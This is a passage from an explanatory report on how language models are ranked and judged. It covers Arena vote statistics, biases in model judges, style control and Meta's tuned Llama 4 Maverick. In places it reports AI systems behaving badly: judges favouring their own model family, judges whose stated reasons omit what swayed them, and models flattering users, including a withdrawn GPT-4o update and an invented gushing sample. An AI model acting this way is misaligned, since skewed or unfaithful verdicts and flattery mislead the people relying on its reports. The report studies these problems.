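The multiplier is 1 for unrelated models. If it is above 1 for related models, votes between them are more one-sided than their scores predict. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

| Bakshi and colleagues' multipliers | 2023–24 votes, ties dropped | 2023–24 votes, ties as half wins | 2025 votes, ties dropped |
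|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%. On Arena's rating scale, the direct votes put the 70B model 105 points ahead, while the shared opponents put it 73 points ahead. With this many votes, the direct win rate is accurate to about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two win rates.

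The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Two versions of one model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. People seem either to see no difference between near-copies or to agree on which is better. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena does, lowers the multiplier for versions of one model from 1.37 to 1.19. The 1.37 estimate rests on only 17 pairs of models, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.76.

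There were far fewer votes in 2025, though they covered 53 newer models. Each of that year's three multipliers is too uncertain to rule out 1 with much confidence, but the three together would be surprising if relatedness made no difference (p = 0.004).

Bakshi and colleagues also found that, in the 2025 data, they could predict how one-sided the votes would be from how similar two models' wording was. Also knowing whether the models were related added almost nothing. In a smaller set of votes from 2024, similar formatting was the best predictor, and relatedness still added something. In both years, similar wording or formatting predicted how one-sided the votes were better than similar meaning did.

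This fits Gentner and Markman's finding that people can list more differences between similar things than between dissimilar ones. When two responses make the same points in the same order, a voter can compare them line by line. If they open as differently as GPT-4o's and Gemini's did on Calvino, the voter has to decide which kind of opening is better, and voters will disagree.

Another possible explanation doesn't involve how people read. Two versions of a model probably do well and badly on the same prompts. These variations in performance partly cancel when the versions are compared, so even a small advantage is easier to detect. If unrelated models' variations are independent, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between two versions. Bakshi and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation is right. When they gave each model a separate score for each of 20 topics, the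 multipliers stayed above 1, so broad differences between topics don't fully explain the multipliers.

None of this changes the leaderboard much. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores from the 2023–24 votes, models moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. No two related models swapped places. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so the related pairs had little influence on the scores.

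A leaderboard tends to understate how much better a new version of a model is than the old one, which matters to a developer trying to measure the improvement. The simple solution is to compare the two versions directly. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave a win rate that was typically within 3 percentage points of the truth. That is enough to detect a clear improvement, but not a win rate as close to even as 53.4%. An estimate based on the two versions' votes against other models stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes there were.

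### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues found that removing as few as two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) changed which model came first. The top two models were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview. The paper is inconsistent about which was first originally, but both votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, so removing them must have moved it from second place to first.

Trying every possible pair of votes would mean refitting the scores more than a billion times. Instead, Huang and colleagues fitted the scores once, then used calculus to estimate how much the gap between the top two models would change if any one vote were removed. They sorted the votes by this estimate, removed the top ones, and refitted the scores to check whether the order had changed. The method can miss a set of votes whose removal would change the order, but the refit confirms any change it does find.

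Upsets affect a model's score the most. Each vote affects the score in proportion to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. Suppose a strong model is 400 points ahead of a weak one, which gives it a 91% chance of winning. The difference is 0.09 if it wins and 0.91 if it loses, so one loss cancels ten wins.

Both votes that Huang and colleagues found were upsets of this kind. In the first, someone asked how to write Python classes that others could install with pip, Python's package installer. The voter preferred the response from Vicuna-13b, a small open model far down the table. In the second, someone asked for ideas for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred the response from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which was in 45th place.

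Huang and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-5.1, to summarize both pairs of responses, list their similarities and differences, and rate each pair from 1 (very similar) to 5 (one clearly better). It rated the first pair 4.5 and the second 5, and favored GPT-4 both times. It described GPT-4's Python answer as a full set of steps with working code, and Vicuna's as an outline that broke off early. For the C++ prompt, it described GPT-4's suggestions as memory allocators, compilers and physics engines, and StripedHyena's as chatbots, image recognition and recommendation systems, many of which have no special connection to C++. Huang and colleagues concluded that the two votes could be seen as outliers, in which a voter chose differently from most people.

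The evidence for that is thin, though it may be right. The method looks for surprising losses, so the votes it finds will nearly always look odd. The second voter's choice can also be defended. The prompt asked for "creative ideas" and added "dont forget im a student". A student who had never written a compiler might well have found a chatbot more creative and more realistic. GPT-5.1 judged the responses mainly on how well they fit C++, which was only one of the things the prompt asked for.

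The result is also less alarming than it sounds. Removing two votes could change the leader because the top two models were almost tied. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1% at random, it stayed first 97% of the time. With the interval-based ranking, changing the set of models in first place required removing 29 votes. The same problem occurs in basketball, where removing 17 of the 109,892 games in an NBA dataset was enough to change the top team.

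This problem matters mainly to people who care which model ranks first, such as a company that wants to advertise its top position, and matters little to anyone who reads a leaderboard as groups of near-equal models.

MT-bench's top ranking was much harder to change by removing votes. The benchmark has 80 questions with follow-ups, written to bring out differences between models in areas such as math, reasoning and writing. Its 3,355 human votes came from 58 expert labelers, mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of those votes, or 2.74%, before Claude-v1 replaced GPT-4 in first place. They suggest that the expert voters and carefully designed questions made the ranking more robust.

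Expert voters are probably not the main reason MT-bench's leader is harder to change. When a model judge voted on the MT-bench questions instead of people, it took 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.67%, to change the leader, a much larger share than on any of the public arenas Huang and colleagues tested. The questions may well have helped. But MT-bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when the top two are further apart. When Huang and colleagues removed every Arena vote involving the second-place model, the number of votes needed to change the leader rose from two to 38.

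### What an average hides

A single score averages over very different prompts. In the same week in November, Arena's table for building web pages had Fable 5.2 first with 1824 points and Carbon fourth with 1769, the reverse of their order in the text table. (Fable ran at a slightly different setting in each.) Scores from different tables aren't comparable, but the gaps between models within each table are. The 55-point gap here means Fable should beat Carbon about 58% of the time. Someone who chose between the two for building websites by looking only at the text table would pick the one rated lower for that task.

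A model's overall win rate depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose model X beats model Y on 70% of coding prompts but only 40% of writing prompts. If 40% of the prompts are about coding and the rest are about writing, X wins 52% overall. If only 20% are about coding, X wins 46% and Y takes the lead.

Arena's mix of prompts changes over time. The ordinary chats it began to count in May 2026 tend to have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Small groups of users can also have little effect on the overall table. When Arena introduced a separate table for expert-level prompts in November 2025, these made up only 5.5% of the prompts it received, so a model could be much better than its rivals for experts and gain very little in the overall table. Arena also publishes tables for several occupations, such as law and medicine, which are a better starting point for people who work in those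 fields.

Averages can hide differences between two models even when both answer the same prompts. Suppose each model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. They may have missed the same 20 questions or completely different ones. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) measures this overlap by dividing the number of questions both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This is Jaccard similarity, which can also measure shared words. If the models missed the same 20 questions, the overlap is 100%. If they shared 10 mistakes, it is 10 out of 30, or 33%.

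Madhyastha applied this to saved responses from 17 models. Some prompts contained instructions that a simple program could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Grok 4 and Qwen3 both followed 86.2% of these instructions. On IFEval, a test made up of such prompts, their errors overlapped by 78.3%, so of every 100 prompts that at least one of the two models failed, the other passed about 22. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 also had similar scores, 84.5% and 85.1%, but their errors overlapped by only 67.9%.

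Two models with equal scores on one kind of task can score very differently on another. Grok 4 and Qwen3 tied on following instructions, but Grok 4 solved 81.8% of math problems with numerical answers and Qwen3 solved 63.4%.

Error overlap could help a company choose a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, since a model that fails on the same prompts won't help much. Madhyastha didn't test whether choosing models this way works, and warns that the overlap is unreliable when either model makes fewer than about ten errors. Madhyastha also doesn't report how much one model's errors overlap between runs. Kelly and colleagues found that models often get a question right on one try and wrong on another, so some of the prompts that only Grok 4 or only Qwen3 got wrong might have had different results on a second run.

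## Letting a language model judge, and checking its verdicts

Distinguishing two models of similar quality can take more than a thousand votes, and few teams can collect that many from people every time they change a model. Many developers therefore use a language model as the judge first and bring in human raters later.

### How Google's teams ran it

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams at Google used a model judge to compare two models. A developer with a new model picks a baseline to compare it with, often the version already in use. They also pick a set of prompts, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, with labels such as "coding" or "email writing". Software collects both models' responses to each prompt, then asks the judge for a verdict and a reason.

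The software converts each verdict to a number. "A is much better" becomes 1.5, "A is better" 1.0 and "A is slightly better" 0.5, and verdicts for B get the corresponding negative numbers. A judge's verdict can change between runs, so the software often runs the judge several times and averages the scores. A wins the prompt if the average is above 0.3, B wins if it is below -0.3, and anything in between is a tie. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024), a fuller paper from the same team, gives a threshold of 0.25 and adds that the two responses swap places in half of the runs.

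Averaging scores can hide a judge's bias toward the response it sees first. Suppose the judge sees one pair six times, three times in each order, and always prefers the first response. Three scores are 1.0 and three are -1.0, so the average is 0 and the pair counts as a tie. The average would also be 0 if the judge had found the responses equally good all six times.

### Nine small wins and one bad loss

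In an invented test with ten prompts, the judge rates A slightly better on nine and much worse on one:

win rate = 9 / 10 = 90%

mean score = (9 × 0.5 − 1.5) / 10 = 0.3

A looks far ahead by win rate, but the mean suggests a lead smaller than "slightly better". If the judge ran only once per prompt, someone with both numbers could work out that the one loss was as bad as the scale allows, because a milder loss would have given a higher mean. With a thousand prompts, many mixtures of scores would fit the same two numbers.

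The developer can't tell from either number what went wrong. A may have recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller, or it may have written a limerick with six lines. The judge could give either one -1.5, but the dose would be a good reason not to release A, and the limerick probably wouldn't. The developer has to read that pair to find out which happened.

### What LLM Comparator shows

Before Google built LLM Comparator, its developers mostly compared responses in spreadsheets, which are awkward for long texts. The tool puts a table of response pairs beside a set of charts. Each row shows the prompt, the two responses, the average score and a summary of the judge's reasons. Words that appear in both responses are green. Clicking on a score opens the separate ratings, so a user can see whether a tie came from six neutral verdicts or from verdicts that favored different responses.

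Another model summarizes the reasons, but only those behind the majority verdict. If four of six ratings favor A, the summary covers those four, and a user has to open the other two to find out why they favored B.

The charts help with three questions. To see when a model does better, users can look at its average score and win rate for each category of prompt, with 95% intervals. Clicking a category limits the table to response pairs from that category.

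Users can look at groups of similar reasons to see why the judge preferred one model. A language model reads a sample of the reasons and proposes a few labels, such as "is more concise". The software assigns each reason to any label close enough to it in meaning, then repeats the process with the remaining reasons until there are ten labels. A chart shows how often the judge gave each kind of reason in favor of A and in favor of B.

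When Kahng and colleagues tested the method on ten pairs of models, the ten labels covered only about 43% of the reasons on average. Two standard clustering methods covered about as few. A reason the judge gave only once, such as the one for A's single bad loss, is especially likely to be missing from the chart.

Users can see how the responses differ by looking at word sequences that one model uses much more than the other. They can also write their own searches of the responses, for example to count words or find bulleted lists. These searches can help check the judge's reasons. If the judge often calls B "more organized", a user can test whether B simply has more lists.

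Google's *LLM Comparator* page offers a public version, which can also compare two prompts for the same model.

### How developers used it

Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool on evaluations they had recently run themselves. Each session took about 45 minutes, including two interviews and a short tutorial. One participant hid the column of scores, read the pairs and predicted what the judge would say. This is a good way to check a judge, because seeing a score first can influence how a person reads the responses. It takes a fair number of pairs, though, because agreeing with the judge on 40 out of 50 shows only that the overall rate of agreement is probably between about 70% and 90%.

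Another participant's model had lost to the baseline. They sorted the pairs by score and read the ones where their model did worst because, they said, the judge is not always right. In one coding pair, their model gave only code, while the baseline gave code and an explanation. The participant suspected that a change they had made to the model was the cause, looked through more coding prompts and found several similar cases. The chart of reasons also had a group called "Provide clear explanations", which favored the baseline.

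A third participant started with a category that had an unusually high win rate. A group of reasons about conciseness led them to count words, and they found several irrelevant responses of only one or two words. The win rate alone would not have suggested a problem.

The sample was small, with six people from one company, some of whom had used earlier versions of the tool. In a later survey of 26 repeat users, 18 said they often or always spent time reading individual prompts and responses. The survey probably overstates how much developers in general read, since it went only to repeat users.

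### Reading in the service of a score

LLM Comparator already combines counting with reading. Berry says its charts and summaries "abstract from the particulars of any given output", which is true of the charts, but the tool also has a table of full responses. The table takes up more than half the screen, and most of the surveyed users regularly read it. Kahng and colleagues wrote that examining single examples and analyzing totals are both essential, and they built the tool because existing ones didn't connect the two.

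Berry's argument is stronger on the purpose of that reading. The participant with the coding prompts read the responses to learn how a change had affected the model, and moved on after finding enough similar cases. A literary scholar might have stayed with one pair and asked what leaving out the explanation implied about the person who wanted the code. The tool allows this kind of reading, but nothing in the study suggests that its users did it.

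### Order

The importance of close reading depends partly on how reliable the judge is. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person had chosen the better response or declared a tie on each of five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

The judges saw each pair in both orders. In both orders, they picked whichever response came first in 15.0% of decisions on average, and whichever came second in 4.2%. They gave the same verdict in both orders only 64.8% of the time. Even Qwen3-32B, which leaned toward the first and second positions about equally, changed almost a third of its verdicts when the responses were swapped.

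The newest of these judges date from 2025, and later ones seem to do better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges it tested. But older and smaller models are still in use, and their bias can vary with the task. GPT-4o-mini usually favored the first response in PRIMEAPE but the second in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries. Among the *BayesJudge* pairs where order affected its choice, it picked whichever summary came second in 273 cases and whichever came first in 27.

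Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the second summary even more strongly in that test. Yet *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested judges on other material, reports a very low average position bias, 0.020, for three Anthropic models, including Haiku 4.5. Developers therefore can't rely on a published figure for their judge and need to swap the order on some of their own pairs.

### Length

People often prefer longer responses too, so a judge that picks the longer one isn't necessarily biased. Mikhailov and colleagues found that, on the same pairs, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2%. For ratings of overall quality, this gap disappeared when the two responses were similar in length and grew to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses usually differ in content too, so this doesn't prove that the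 judges were reacting to length itself.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares responses padded with filler to shorter versions, to separate a preference for length from a preference for content. Three of the five judges preferred the padded responses, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter response was missing some of the content, all five judges usually chose the complete one.

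Recent results conflict on whether language model judges favor longer responses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a bias toward wordiness in all five of its 2026 judges, while *Reliability without Validity* found almost none in 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Reliability without Validity* used only one set of instructions and one measure of length, and it warns against generalizing from its result.

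### A model's own family

A judge that ranks its own responses first may be biased, or its responses may be the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical responses, separates these possibilities by comparing how different judges rank the same response. Suppose model X ranks its own response first and the other judges give it an average rank of 2.5. The difference of 1.5 places suggests that X favors its own response, because the other judges should also have ranked it near the top if it were good. But the other judges may favor their own responses too, which would push X's down and make X look more biased than it is.

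Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with those of people and other judges. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favored the related model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points, with the largest figure for GPT-5 judging GPT-4. A shared model family doesn't fully explain this favoritism, because GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavored GPT-4's by 7.0.

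This bias matters most when two models are close. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of coding sessions, in which they had done the work themselves. Both judges preferred GPT-5.5's work on average, but their scores differed by about 4% of the full range. On Google's scale, 4% would be 0.12 points, enough to turn a narrow win of 0.35 into a tie.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

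The usual remedy for position bias is to run each pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, counts a win only when the judge prefers the same response both times. This removes the advantage of going first, but it can also change the win rate, depending on how the developer counts split verdicts. Suppose a judge has no position bias and picks response A 80% of the time, independently in each order. It picks A both times in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), B both times in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and a different response each time in the other 32%. If the splits count as half wins, A's win rate is still 80%. If the developer drops them, A's win rate rises to 94% (64 / 68).

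Swapping the order also can't help much if the judge mostly chooses by position. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family disagreed with a balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons. The paper estimates that in about 88% of its choices in a single order, the judge picked the first response because of its position, although the disagreement had looked like extreme favoritism toward some family of models. Swapping removes those choices but leaves few real preferences to count.

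A judge can also give a stable verdict that people disagree with:

| Mikhailov and colleagues' results | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 46.6% |

Always giving the most common human verdict for each language and criterion would have matched people's verdicts 66.0% of the time, more often than any judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is partly because people called most pairs equal on safety and truthfulness, while the judges called far fewer of them ties. The human verdicts are imperfect too. Only one person labeled each pair, although someone then reviewed the work, so we can't tell from the study how often two people would have agreed. Song and colleagues found that even professional translators often disagreed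 about which of two translations was better.

To avoid favoritism, developers can choose a judge from a different family than the models they are testing, or use a panel of judges. Panels work well when the judges make different mistakes. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict and the person gave a different one. The majority vote of the five agreed with people 68.2% of the time, slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone. Judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than judges from different families did, so choosing a panel from several companies may not add much independence.

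To reduce length bias, developers can tell the judge to ignore length or cut both responses to the same size. Cutting is risky because it may remove the part that made the longer response better.

### Whether the stated reason explains the verdict

Developers often ask judges for reasons, hoping to catch bad verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' reasons without seeing the prompt or the responses, and say which response each reason favored. When the judge's verdict was wrong (it differed from the human label), readers still identified that verdict from 87% of the reasons, and the human's verdict from only 2%. A clear and coherent reason is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

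The judge's stated reason may also leave out what influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of responses with made-up labels, such as a note that one was from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the labels without changing the responses. If the labels had no effect, the judge should pick the first response equally often both times. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and checked how often the judge's reason mentioned the label.

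| Marioriyad and colleagues' results for date labels | Change in how often the judge picked the first response | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 16 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | 29 points | 5% |

A date can be relevant, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date. GPT-4o never gave this sensible reason for preferring the newer answer. The date should matter much less for stories, but the judges still followed it without saying so.

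As well as leaving out things that affect its verdicts, a judge can mention things that barely affect them. When the labels gave the writers' ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned the labels in 46% of its reasons for factual answers, but swapping the labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

All six judges were fairly old models, and the instructions asked only for a brief reason, so newer judges with more room to explain might do better. The results still suggest caution about LLM Comparator's chart of reasons, which counts the reasons judges gave. If a judge often calls B "more concise", a word count can show whether B is shorter, but not whether the judge preferred B for that reason. To test that, a developer could lengthen B's responses without changing their content and ask the judge again.

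### When users and metrics disagreed

*LEXARA* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) describes a tool for comparing models that use charts and text to answer questions about data. The tool takes several of the usual precautions by recommending a judge from outside the families of the models under test, running each evaluation three times by default, and having the judge score each response separately against a reference answer. Users can see the judge's reasons next to the charts and overrule its scores.

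Six developers used Lexara in their own work for two weeks and kept diaries. They generally liked its scores but sometimes disagreed with them after inspecting the outputs themselves. One wrote, "It recommended the mini, but my tally favored another." Another noticed subtle visual flaws that the scores didn't reflect, and empty graphs sometimes scored highly. One bar chart had the right data but lacked tooltips, the small boxes that appear when someone points at part of a chart. Human raters marked it down because tooltips help people explore data, but the judge gave it a fairly high score for interactivity.

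The scores sometimes reflected differences that users had missed. One developer wondered why two charts that looked identical hadn't received a perfect score. The difference was in the code for the tooltips, which appear only when someone points at the chart.

Palani and Setlur also compared Lexara's scores with ratings from two people on 120 responses. The correlation was 0.82 for whether the text matched the facts, and 0.57 to 0.71 for the other measures of the text, such as how insightful it was. Both raters had already used Lexara in the diary study and had practiced applying its criteria, so people new to the tool might agree with it less.

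The six developers' rankings of the models also matched Lexara's average scores fairly well, with correlations of 0.79 for charts and 0.74 for text. But the developers ranked the models after two weeks of looking at the scores, which may have influenced their rankings. The Google participant who hid the scores before reading avoided this problem.

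## What voters reward, and what happens when developers aim for it

Voters on Arena click a button without giving a reason, so someone who voted for A in the invented pair about the sister may have liked its ready-made sentence or disliked B's sympathy. A model judge does give a reason for its verdict, though it may not be the real one.

Collecting more votes can show what winning responses have in common, though not why any one person chose a particular response. If responses with lists keep winning, voters probably like lists, or something that tends to come with them. It is hard to tell which, and researchers can only find patterns in features they think to measure.

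Voters may also have preferences that nobody else can see. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they meant by it, so they treat a vote as a sign of what suited that person rather than which response was correct. To check that people weren't voting at random, the researchers had three expert annotators judge 100 of the same pairs. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

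### Style control, step by step

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, when the Chatbot Arena ranking didn't match many people's experience. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked surprisingly low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain how they tested whether length and formatting were responsible.

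They start by counting four things in each response: tokens, headers, bold phrases and list items. For each pair, they turn each count into a relative difference. For length, this is:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do responses of 40 and 20 tokens, but the relative difference is 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, for the first pair and 20 / 60, or 0.33, for the second. The relative difference better reflects how different the responses look on a screen.

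The next step adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B + style points) / 400))

The style points are a weighted sum of the four differences. In the invented pair, B has 39 words and A has 23, so B's length difference, measured in words instead of tokens, is 16 / 62, or 0.26. If the weight for length is 100 points, B gets 26 points for being longer. If the two models also have equal scores, the formula gives B a 54% chance of winning.

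The software estimates the weights and the scores together from the votes. It can separate the effect of length from a model's score because the model's responses are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If models tend to do better in the battles where they wrote more, length gets a larger weight, and models that usually write more lose some of their score.

In 2024, this changed the ranking a good deal. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Both rankings used the same votes, so the whole change came from how LMSYS counted them.

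Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document tables both with and without style control, according to its *Arena Leaderboard Dataset*. Its tables for building web pages and for generating images and video come in only one version. A large difference between a model's ranks with and without style control is a good reason to read some of its responses before choosing it.

### When the form is part of the content

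Style control can't separate a preference for length from a preference for something that makes responses longer. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes a response longer and may also make its answer more accurate. If voters reward the accuracy, style control still attributes some of the effect to length. Li and colleagues wanted to settle this with randomized trials in which they would vary the length or formatting themselves.

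A randomized trial would still need two versions of a response that say the same thing in different forms, and these don't always exist. In the invented pair, A tells the person to keep it short and adds that they don't owe the sister a list of reasons. A is also short and lists no reasons, so it is an example of what it recommends. Adding 16 words to match B's length would weaken the example, even if the added words were sensible.

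Caveats raise the same problem. "Take two tablets, unless you are on blood thinners" is longer than "Take two tablets", and the extra words may be the most important ones. A numbered list is decoration when it breaks up loosely related remarks, but in instructions for wiring a plug, the order of the steps is part of the information. The software counts the list the same way in both cases. A reader can usually tell the difference in a few seconds, but can't check a million pairs this way.

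### Citations that support nothing

Responses from models that search the web also have visible citations. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on 13 such models between March and May 2025, in a separate part of Arena's site. They added new features to the formula, as style control does. Longer responses did better, though length had less than half as much effect when people just wanted to look up a fact. Responses with more citations also did better.

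They then used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. The model split the responses into separate claims and judged whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The researchers counted each kind of citation and estimated its effect on votes. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which is practically the same. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

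The simplest explanation is that most voters see the citations but don't open them. Another is that a response making more claims has room for more citations of every kind, so some of the effect may come from voters liking fuller answers. Miroyan and colleagues say their results are correlations. But neither explanation suggests that voters checked the sources, so a high rank on a search leaderboard is weak evidence that a model's citations support what it writes.

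The type of source mattered too. Responses citing technical sites, blogs or social media did slightly better than others, and responses citing Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers read some of the losing responses and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for a question about current events. In one battle about sports news, the preference was reasonable because the winning response cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had newer information than the Wikipedia article cited by the losing response.

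Voters' preferences also depend on the kind of question they ask. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena both with and without web search, and hid the citations. The version with search won 143 battles, the version without it won 156, and 245 were ties. In the search arena, the version without search lost to models with search by 126 to 90. It faced a range of opponents there, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that search helps much more when people ask questions that need it.

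### How much style explains

Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles without using the meaning of the responses. The method used 11 features, including word count, bold text, the number of paragraphs, and scores for hedging and flattery. Given a random winning response and a random losing one, it gives the winner the higher score 65.6% of the time. Word count was the best predictor. Flattery made no detectable difference, although a simple score may miss most of the ways a response can flatter.

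Liu also reports a McFadden R² of 0.044, which measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much better predictions based on style fit the votes than a constant guess does. Liu takes it to mean that style leaves about 96% of the variance in people's preferences unexplained, but McFadden R² isn't quite a share of variance. A forecaster who named a favorite in every battle, gave it a 62% chance and was right 62% of the time would get about the same R². Style therefore gives a real but modest advantage in predicting the winner.

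Liu then looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points. Model identity now barely helped predict the winner, scoring 53% on the same measure, while style still scored 58.5%. Liu concludes that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant" in which formatting decides between evenly matched models.

This goes too far, because Liu picked battles between models with similar win rates, so the models' names were bound to predict very little. A score of 58.5% is also not far from the 50% that guessing would give, so content could still explain many of the votes. Even between equal models, one response may be longer because the other model misunderstood the question or stopped early. The result still shows that style predicts some votes that the models' overall strength can't explain.

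### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer who knows what voters like can train a model to provide it. In April 2025, Meta released a set of models called Llama 4 and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on Chatbot Arena. Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for what it called "conversationality", that it never released. When the arena added the version people could download to its leaderboard a few days later, that version ranked about 32nd.

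LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer about this, and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could read them. Many of the responses are long and excitable, with jokes, exclamation marks and emoji, and they often praise the question before getting to the answer. A response to the prompt about the sister might have begun like this:

> Response C (invented): Oh, what a big-hearted question! 💛 Money and family might be the trickiest combo on Earth, and the fact that you're even asking shows how much you care. Let's unpack this together! 🎉

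C is already longer than all of A but doesn't yet include an answer about whether to tell the sister. The only evidence for its praise of the person's caring is that they asked. It also doesn't address "again", the most informative word in the prompt. The same opening would suit almost any question about money and relatives.

LMArena responded by extending style control to cover tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* explains that the new version also counts emoji and uses a Gemini model to label each response's tone, from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that with these features included, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. This adjustment would account for C's two emoji and cheerful tone, but it has no feature for failing to answer the question.

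Some voters probably enjoyed the jokes, and a cheerful response can be a good one, so the votes don't show that the voters were fooled. But a voter sees an anonymous model's responses only once or twice, and the votes measured that experience. Someone who uses a model for work may read fifty of its responses in a day and get tired of the praise by the third. Later that month, OpenAI faced a related problem and withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter its users.

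### Choosing the best of many private tests

Meta had tried many versions before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena led by researchers at Cohere, whose own models appear in the rankings, counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. Including a separate arena for images, Meta had 43. Developers could see their variants' scores privately before deciding which model to release, so the public never saw the scores of the others.

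A developer that tests many model variants and keeps the one with the highest score can raise its score even if all the variants are equally good. Scores contain random error, and the highest score tends to be one that the error raised.

The Cohere-led team tested this by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores' error margins overlap, so the difference was noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the best of several scores benefits from this noise.

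The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the benefit. The critique reports its simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the spread between variants determined the result, and that the researchers had picked that spread themselves. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

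A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. With 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants will, on average, score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Ties would reduce this excess slightly because they make the votes less variable. New votes after the release reduce it further. If the top-scoring variant collects another 3,000 votes and all 6,000 count equally, about half of the excess remains.

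Even 11 points can matter at the top of the table. In the November 2026 text table, only 24 points separated first place from seventh.

But this calculation assumes that the variants are equally good, and Meta's probably weren't. If 27 variants differ in tone, the developer can find out which tone voters like best. New votes won't remove the resulting gain in score, because voters really prefer the winning variant. Arena sees that as a benefit of testing, since it helps developers identify their best models. However, that depends on whether the variant that wins votes also serves people best afterwards, and the experimental Maverick suggests it may not.

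### Unequal data

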